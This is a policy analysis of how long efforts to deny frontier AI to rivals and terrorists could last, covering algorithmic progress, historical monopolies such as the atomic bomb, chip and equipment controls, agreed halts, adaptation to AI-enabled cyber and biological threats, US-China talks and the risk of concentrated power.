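How far this could go depends on the returns to research. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r, where r is the number researchers try to estimate. More efficient algorithms let the same chips do more AI research. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, because each round of research produces more than enough extra labour for the next, but the process dies out if r is below 1. According to Ho, published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Some of them assumed that algorithms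 improve only threefold a year, and his faster rate would raise those estimates several times over.

He nevertheless considers a runaway process less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence. If the biggest gains depend on large training runs, a laboratory can't get them just by adding more AI researchers. He still sees about a 15% chance that efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year. Automated researchers might find methods that need no extra compute, or get large gains from better training data.

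Measurements up to late 2026 don't settle the question. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of leading models began to improve nearly twice as fast around April 2024. Their test is sensitive, but it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none. Reasoning models, which spread from late 2024, also explain the change at least as well as automated research does. In cybersecurity, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's earlier trend, which could reflect either a sustained acceleration or a single year of unusually fast progress.

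The AISI and Epoch AI measurements given earlier show no clear trend in the followers' lag, which should be growing if the leaders' advantage were compounding. However, the measurements would not detect a growing lead in models that the leading companies keep for their own research.

Even if the lead grows, the rival still reaches the older capabilities. It may reach them sooner, because faster research at the leader produces more methods to steal. Automating research also takes fewer resources over time, so the leader is the only one able to do it for a limited period. At sixteenfold progress, the capped rival would have its own automated researchers after 1.7 years, unless the leader had used the interval to stop it. The compounding argument is therefore a reason to expect the leader to stay ahead at the frontier, but it is little reassurance to someone worried about a particular weapon.

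### How long earlier monopolies lasted

| Technology | First to have it | Next to have it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| IBM System/360 computers | IBM's customers, 1965 | Soviet copies, 1972 | About 7 years |
| RSA-type encryption | British intelligence, in secret, 1973 | American academics, 1977 | 4 years |

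#### The atomic bomb

American officials expected their monopoly on the atomic bomb to last much longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build one. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

Spies were one reason for the error. *Stalin and the Bomb*, by the historian David Holloway, estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, so espionage may have shortened America's monopoly by two to three years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's workers spied for Moscow, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The most important spies were the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall.

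The stolen designs also undermined a control on materials. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore. The simplest kind of bomb needs a lot of uranium-235, which would have been slow and expensive to separate from the Soviets' poor ore. But that ore was good enough to make plutonium, and spies had supplied the complicated design for a plutonium bomb. An AI laboratory that lacks chips could similarly benefit from a stolen method that needs less compute.

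Another historian, Michael Gordin, questions whether the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received. He accepts that the material spared them much uncertainty. The Smyth Report, an official history that the American government published within a week of bombing Hiroshima, also showed thousands of Soviet engineers which problems they had to solve.

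Even a short monopoly can matter. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. If Holloway is right about how much time the spies saved, the Korean War might have started later without them, or not at all.

The United States remained far ahead after losing its monopoly. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States had well over a hundred, and it was also first to develop the hydrogen bomb. The access and performance effects were both at work, but the American lead did not change the fact that the Soviet Union now had the bomb.

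#### Cold War computers

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and the first copies appeared in 1972, after IBM had introduced the successor, System/370. The Soviet Union never caught up in computing, but its choice to copy old machines and its poor manufacturing probably contributed as much as the controls did.

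Companies also evaded CoCom's controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold equipment for making quieter submarine propellers to a Soviet shipyard. Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the equipment arrived, so it is hard to say how much time the sale saved the Soviets.

The US government had to relax its export limits on computers as ordinary products improved. In 1996 American companies needed a licence to sell civilian buyers in Russia or China a computer that could do more than 7 billion theoretical operations a second. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190 billion, because much more powerful machines had become widely available. That is an increase of about 1.7-fold a year, which is slow compared with any of the estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve.

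#### Encryption

Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973. It lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. GCHQ kept his work secret, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found the same method in 1977 and published it. Secrets can also last much longer. IBM and the US National Security Agency knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, but outside researchers didn't publish it until around 1990.

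American export controls on encryption could not stop foreigners from learning the published methods, but they kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products until the late 1990s. Companies generally could not export products with keys longer than 40 bits, and many sold a weaker version abroad. In 1995 a French student broke one 40-bit key in eight days, using borrowed time on about 120 workstations. Strong encryption had been available for free since 1991, when Phil Zimmermann released his program PGP. An AI regime might similarly slow down ordinary users and companies without holding back a determined laboratory.

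These monopolies lasted three to seven years, while Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by about seven months. The Soviet Union had to build an industry before it could make plutonium, but Chinese laboratories already train large models and can study American ones as soon as they go on sale.

### Does full suppression last longer?

Preventing rival projects altogether may not avoid this decay. Barnett finds that most of the same trends also undermine an agreed ban on training runs above a certain size.

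Better algorithms are the clearest example. The MIRI draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and leave those under 10^22 unmonitored. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 operations to train today, though nobody knows the true figure. A developer could train it within the limit once algorithms became 100 times more efficient, which would take the same time as it would for the capped rival.

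| Yearly algorithmic progress | Until a monitored run of 10^24 operations is enough | Until an unmonitored run of 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.5 times | 11.4 years | 22.7 years |

The governments could lower the limits as algorithms improve, but they would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors there would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Barnett thinks compute controls would become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

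Distributed training could weaken the denial sooner. Developers are learning to train one model across many small, scattered clusters, each of which might be below the size that inspectors monitor. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or asking internet providers to look for the characteristic flow of data between clusters. A skilled developer might be able to disguise that flow.

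An agreed halt has an advantage over the other forms of denial because it also stops the leader. With no new frontier model, rivals have nothing more advanced to distil or steal, and no proof that a particular approach works, so the catch-up rates of 16 to 60 times a year would probably not apply. If the halt also restricted research, progress might slow to roughly the rate in the last row of the table. Barnett believes a halt of more than a few months needs such restrictions, although a secret government programme would be hard to rule out.

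Suppression by sabotage or force lacks this advantage if the leader continues its own project. The leader keeps producing new models and methods that others can steal, while the projects it has to find and stop get smaller and easier to hide. It would have to rely on its growing superiority to find them, so success would again depend on whether its lead compounds, which is uncertain.

Barnett also rates how easily governments could reverse each kind of failure.

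| Can governments reverse it? | Examples |
|---|---|
| Yes | States refuse inspections; companies lobby against limits; nobody trusts the devices that monitor chips |
| With difficulty | Untracked chips spread; more countries learn to make them; distributed training improves; research limits fail |
| Almost certainly not | Algorithms become more efficient; someone trains or releases a dangerous model |

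A dangerous model is hard to deal with because running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Deleting the model does not solve the problem, because training leaves copies on many machines and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that none survive. If the model can do AI research, someone with even a small cluster could use it to find better algorithms, which would shorten every waiting time in the tables.

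## Choosing how far to go, and preparing for the end of the regime

Every form of denial weakens over time, so a government has to plan for the day when the rival or the terrorist group gets the capability anyway, and it can work backwards from that day. Suppose open-weight models acquire a new hacking ability seven months after the leader's best model, and hospitals need 18 months to replace the software that this ability endangers. The government is 11 months short. To gain those months by denial alone, it would have to multiply its present compute advantage by about twelve, according to the earlier formula and assuming that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Helping the hospitals finish six months sooner would do as much good as a fourfold increase in that advantage. So would a six-month warning from testers that the ability was coming, if the hospitals started work at once.

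### Matching the regime to the threat

The preparations needed by the deadline depend on the threat. Against terrorists, the government needs working defences. Against a rival state, it needs a deal, a plan for keeping its lead, or armed forces that already use the new systems. If it fears losing control of AI, it needs either reliable safety methods or an agreement under which everyone stops development. A lead helps with this last threat only if the leader is willing to slow down and use the time to work on safety.

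The table compares the main measures. The times come from the examples in earlier sections, and the conflict ratings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Time it can buy | What it depends on | Risk of conflict | Burden on allies and citizens | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | About 7 to 11 months, for a 5- to 11-fold compute advantage | Honest suppliers and checks on rented chips | Low, though the rival may retaliate in trade | Foreign data centres must check customers; chipmakers lose sales | Easy to lift, but the rival keeps any industry it has built |
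| Equipment controls | Probably years, if the rival's yields stay low | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Low, with the same threat of retaliation | Allied toolmakers lose a large market | Easy to lift, but nobody can take back machines already sold |
| Infosecurity | Saves about 3 months (one stolen method) to 20 months (stolen weights) | Long preparation and willing companies | Low | Vetting and secrecy for staff, hardest on foreigners | Easy to relax |
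| Delayed release of models | Up to a month for each month of delay | No other developer publishing an equal model | Low | Customers and allies wait | Easy before release, impossible after |
| Agreed halt | About 3 to 11 years before better algorithms defeat the limits | An accurate count of chips, and limits on research | Low among members, high if an outsider refuses | Inspections, restricted research, no new frontier models | Quick to leave while the chips are intact |
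| Sabotage or force | About 3 months if it destroys half the rival's chips, 10 if it destroys 90% | Finding the projects and blocking new chips | Very high | The danger of war | Impossible |

A government can't simply add these times together. Chip controls might give it an 11-month lead that a thief removes in a day by copying the weights. Some measures also interfere with each other. Marsh observes that bad security works a little like transparency, because rivals can see what a laboratory is doing. SL5 would stop nearly all theft but might persuade China that America was hiding an intelligence explosion, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

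Preparation needs to start first on the measures that take longest to prepare, even if the government never uses them. For a future agreement, Marsh wants a tested plan for converting data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. Companies could then keep their main source of income during a halt and would have less reason to lobby against it. The conversion would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, who would have to be trained before a deal is signed.

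### Adaptation buffers

Toner argues that trying to keep dangerous abilities from small groups forever is the wrong goal, because the controls have to reach more people as developing those abilities takes less compute. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take about 280 in two years and eight in four. Inspectors would end up searching universities, small companies and people's homes, and would still miss some projects.

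Toner proposes treating the delay as an adaptation buffer, the limited time after a government learns what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and before they can do it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly describes the lag of open models as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed ones. Toner would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and imposing modest restrictions, such as keeping the newest models private for a while.

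In 2025 she thought one buffer had already begun. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and she took this as a clear enough forecast to start work on defences. If that ability spreads in the couple of years she considers typical, most of the buffer has now gone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that models have already surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests related to biological and chemical misuse, and that users can consistently get round the safeguards.

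### What to build while the regime lasts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Nonproliferation acts on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three by making dangerous use harder (avoidance), stopping it from succeeding (defence) or limiting the damage afterwards (remedy). The paper compares this with climate policy, in which countries cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

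A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping that someone will give away a password. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by training employees and letting very few of them open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer of the stolen files can't tell which designs work.

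The table applies the same scheme to the two dangers that worry Toner most. The cyber measures come mainly from Bernardi and colleagues, and the biological ones from Toner and from Kapoor and Narayanan.

| | Cyberattack on a power grid | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements to prosecute attackers abroad, better detection of intruders | Screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials |
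| Defence | AI tools that find and fix flaws, shared warnings between operators | Early detection of outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment |
| Remedy | Spare capacity, rapid repair plans, compensation | Factories that can quickly make vaccines and treatments |

Most of these measures work regardless of which model the attacker used or how he got it. This is the main reason Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat nonproliferation, and the damage would be greater in a country that had neglected its other defences.

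They cite the internet as a precedent. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and getting better at distributing fixes, and governments did not restrict computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any human have been free for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders have better access to the systems they test.

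The comparison is encouraging about finding flaws but less so about fixing them. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into attacks before users had the update, so a defender who finds every flaw first can still lose to an attacker who reads the fix. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are in real danger, and they don't expect a smooth transition.

Resilience also has a political disadvantage. A president can order export controls alone, whereas better defences require legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan say the American government is bad at. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes resilience efforts in general as "uneven and largely untested". *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an American plan that requires federally funded researchers to buy DNA from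 suppliers that screen their orders. The rule doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, such as terrorists, so it protects the public only if it leads suppliers to screen all their customers.

#### When to lift a restriction

Defences could also determine when restrictions end. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) judges the release of an open-weight model by comparing the danger it creates with what society can absorb. A model might be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years, once hospitals have replaced their software. This is a better rule than a fixed delay because it gives developers who want to publish a reason to help with the defences.

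Published weights become available in every country at once, so a model that Britain can defend against may reach attackers in a country whose hospitals still use old software. Neither the developer nor the British government will suffer the harm. A government that applied the rule seriously would have to consider the weakest likely target, and perhaps pay to protect targets abroad.

### Where adaptation may not be enough

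MIRI is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. An attacker needs one pathogen that works, but defenders have to detect that pathogen, develop a vaccine or treatment, and deliver it to a very large number of people while the disease spreads.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker with a recipe for a weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text, and that governments can interfere at each of these stages. Their argument applies before a disease is released, while MIRI's is strongest once it is spreading, so neither fully answers the other. A government that accepts both should spend first on screening and tracking, and keep restrictions on biological abilities longer than those on hacking. If AI starts to replace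 the practical skills too, the case for long restrictions becomes much stronger.

Toner doubts that adaptation would succeed if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She still prefers adaptation because she expects the alternative to be intrusive and ineffective.

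She explicitly excludes the danger that people lose control of AI. She writes that societies have long experience of criminals using new tools, but no experience of machines more capable than themselves. A reader can therefore accept her case on terrorism and still support an agreed halt on frontier projects.

### Does denial bring a rival to the table?

Chip export controls could make an agreement between America and China more or less likely. Marsh reports that opinions within the AI Futures Project vary on whether the controls are good or bad, and he admits to "significant sign-uncertainty" about measures that strengthen America's position if talks fail. If America wants a deal and China is delaying, controls may make racing less attractive to China and persuade it to negotiate. If both already lean towards a deal, controls may make racing look safer to Washington, which would then lose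 interest in an agreement.

The disagreement depends on whether controls reduce the rival's expected gain from a race by more than they raise the leader's. If they do, an agreement becomes easier to reach. Suppose, as an invented example, that a deal is worth 100 points to the United States and China together, and each expects 40 points from a race. Neither will accept less than that, so they have 20 points left to bargain over. Controls then raise America's expected gain from racing to 60. If they also cut China's to 10, the margin grows to 30 points, and China has a strong reason to sign. If they cut China's only to 30, the margin shrinks to 10, and a dispute over inspections could be enough to prevent a deal.

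Controls can also make a later agreement harder to verify. Marsh points out that restrictions on chips encourage smuggling, and inspectors will have trouble finding smuggled chips. He is somewhat more hopeful about restricting chipmaking equipment while selling China chips with built-in location checks or similar devices. China would get more compute, but both sides would know where it was. However, China's suspicion of tracking in the H20 chip suggests that it might refuse such devices.

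The remote-access rule of November 2026 was a small test. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent had pushed for months for a step that would show resolve, and that the rule came hours before he left for Asia with President Trump. The summit went ahead despite Beijing's threat of countermeasures, and on 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026).

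So the rule did not drive China away in the first week. The case that it brought China closer is much weaker, because the meeting was already planned and the two leaders agreed on no limits for frontier AI. China also had other reasons for restraint, including a tariff truce that runs into January. The day before China extended the suspension, Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of the controls, returned as head of Nvidia with President Trump's help.

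China can also restrict exports to America. It first banned the mineral exports in December 2024 in retaliation for chip controls, and it produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers need. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said that Beijing is ready to answer further restrictions in kind. The same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years. If China expects the controls to loosen anyway, it has little reason to make concessions to get them removed.

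What the leader asks for may matter as much as the pressure it applies. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at Trivium, says in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. That makes keeping dangerous models from terrorists a more promising subject for talks than keeping China behind. Bessent has named the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorist groups as a possible topic, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

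China has also begun to restrict its own technology. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* describes a draft list that could limit exports of models with two trillion parameters or more, which would include Kimi K3. If Beijing counted publishing weights as an export, the list could also limit the open release of these models, which American law cannot prevent.

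### The danger of concentrated power

Keeping frontier AI from rivals and criminals leaves it with a few domestic companies and officials. Marsh thinks Plan B, in which the US government builds a lead and sabotages uncooperative projects, would make it much easier for leaders to amass power. They could claim that exclusive access to the best models is strategically necessary and that transparency would slow the country down.

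An American national project could be a bad trade, judging by MIRI's ratings. MIRI rates the present course, with light regulation and several competing companies, as high risk for misuse and medium risk for war and harmful lock-in. It rates a national project as low risk for misuse but high risk for the other two. Lock-in deserves a lot of weight, because a country can recover from most terrorist attacks but might never get rid of a government that controlled superintelligence.

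Leaving companies alone is also dangerous, since only a few can afford frontier training. Marsh thinks that America is fairly resistant to coups and that much of the risk comes from laboratory leaders acting in secret. He therefore wants Congress to set up a small joint committee on AGI with the power to summon those leaders and obtain confidential information. Its members would come from both parties, which would make it a better check than a few officials appointed by the president.

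Kapoor and Narayanan are most wary of new government powers that act on expected harm, restrict people who have done nothing wrong and bypass normal lawmaking. The directive of June 2026 did all three, since a single letter cut off every foreign user of two models. Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that such powers would become permanent, because each new technology with dangerous uses would bring another demand for them.

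Favouritism is a more immediate problem. An American executive order, EO 14409, provides for classified assessments of models' cyber abilities and for early access to frontier models by "trusted partners". One project listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would add independent assessment and published criteria for choosing the partners. Without these safeguards, officials could reward friendly companies with the best AI months before their competitors, and outsiders would find it hard to object to a classified decision.

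The danger grows as restrictions get stricter. Controls on chip exports leave several companies competing at home, with millions of customers. Limiting a model to selected partners for half a year gives those partners a temporary advantage. A single secret project with SL5 security and no outside evaluators comes closest to the danger Marsh describes. A government can accept the milder measures and reject the single secret project. It can also give every restriction an expiry date, so that the legislature has to vote to keep it.

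### Signs that a regime is failing

Officials should decide in advance how to respond if their controls start to fail, because a government in that position will be tempted to tighten them whether or not that would help.

- The gap shrinks on private tests at two successive releases. One reading is not enough, since AISI's estimates span several months. Officials should look for the cause before acting. Copying calls for stricter checks on customers, and smuggling for inspections of data centres. If better algorithms are responsible, tightening will gain little, and the government should bring forward its deadlines for defences.

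- Rented compute keeps growing after February 2027, when the grace period in the remote-access rule ends. The forecast that rentals would supply a third of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2027 gives a baseline. If the actual share is close to that, the government must either penalise suppliers and lower the limit, or drop the rule and spare its allies the paperwork.

- The rival's factories improve. If SMIC's yield rose from 40% to 60%, it would get half as many good chips again from the same wafers, and mass production of Chinese high-bandwidth memory could matter even more. The leader should then try to trade chip sales for inspections while China still wants the chips. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, though he thought its own industry was probably many years behind.

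- Someone steals the weights of a frontier model. This calls for action the same day. The government should assume that the thief can run the model without safeguards, give defenders access to it at once and warn its allies. The developer should keep its next model off the affected systems until investigators know how the thief got in.

- Allies start to leave. They might license equipment that Washington wants to withhold, or move public services to Chinese open models, on which developers already base roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face. The leader can offer binding guarantees of access to its own models. If that fails, it should give up the controls its allies resent most in order to keep the few it can't run without them, above all those on lithography.

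- The lead holds, but the work it was meant to allow is late. Hospitals still run the old software, safety researchers have no extra compute, or nobody has drafted a proposal for the rival. The government then has to fund that work or lift the restrictions that no longer serve a purpose.
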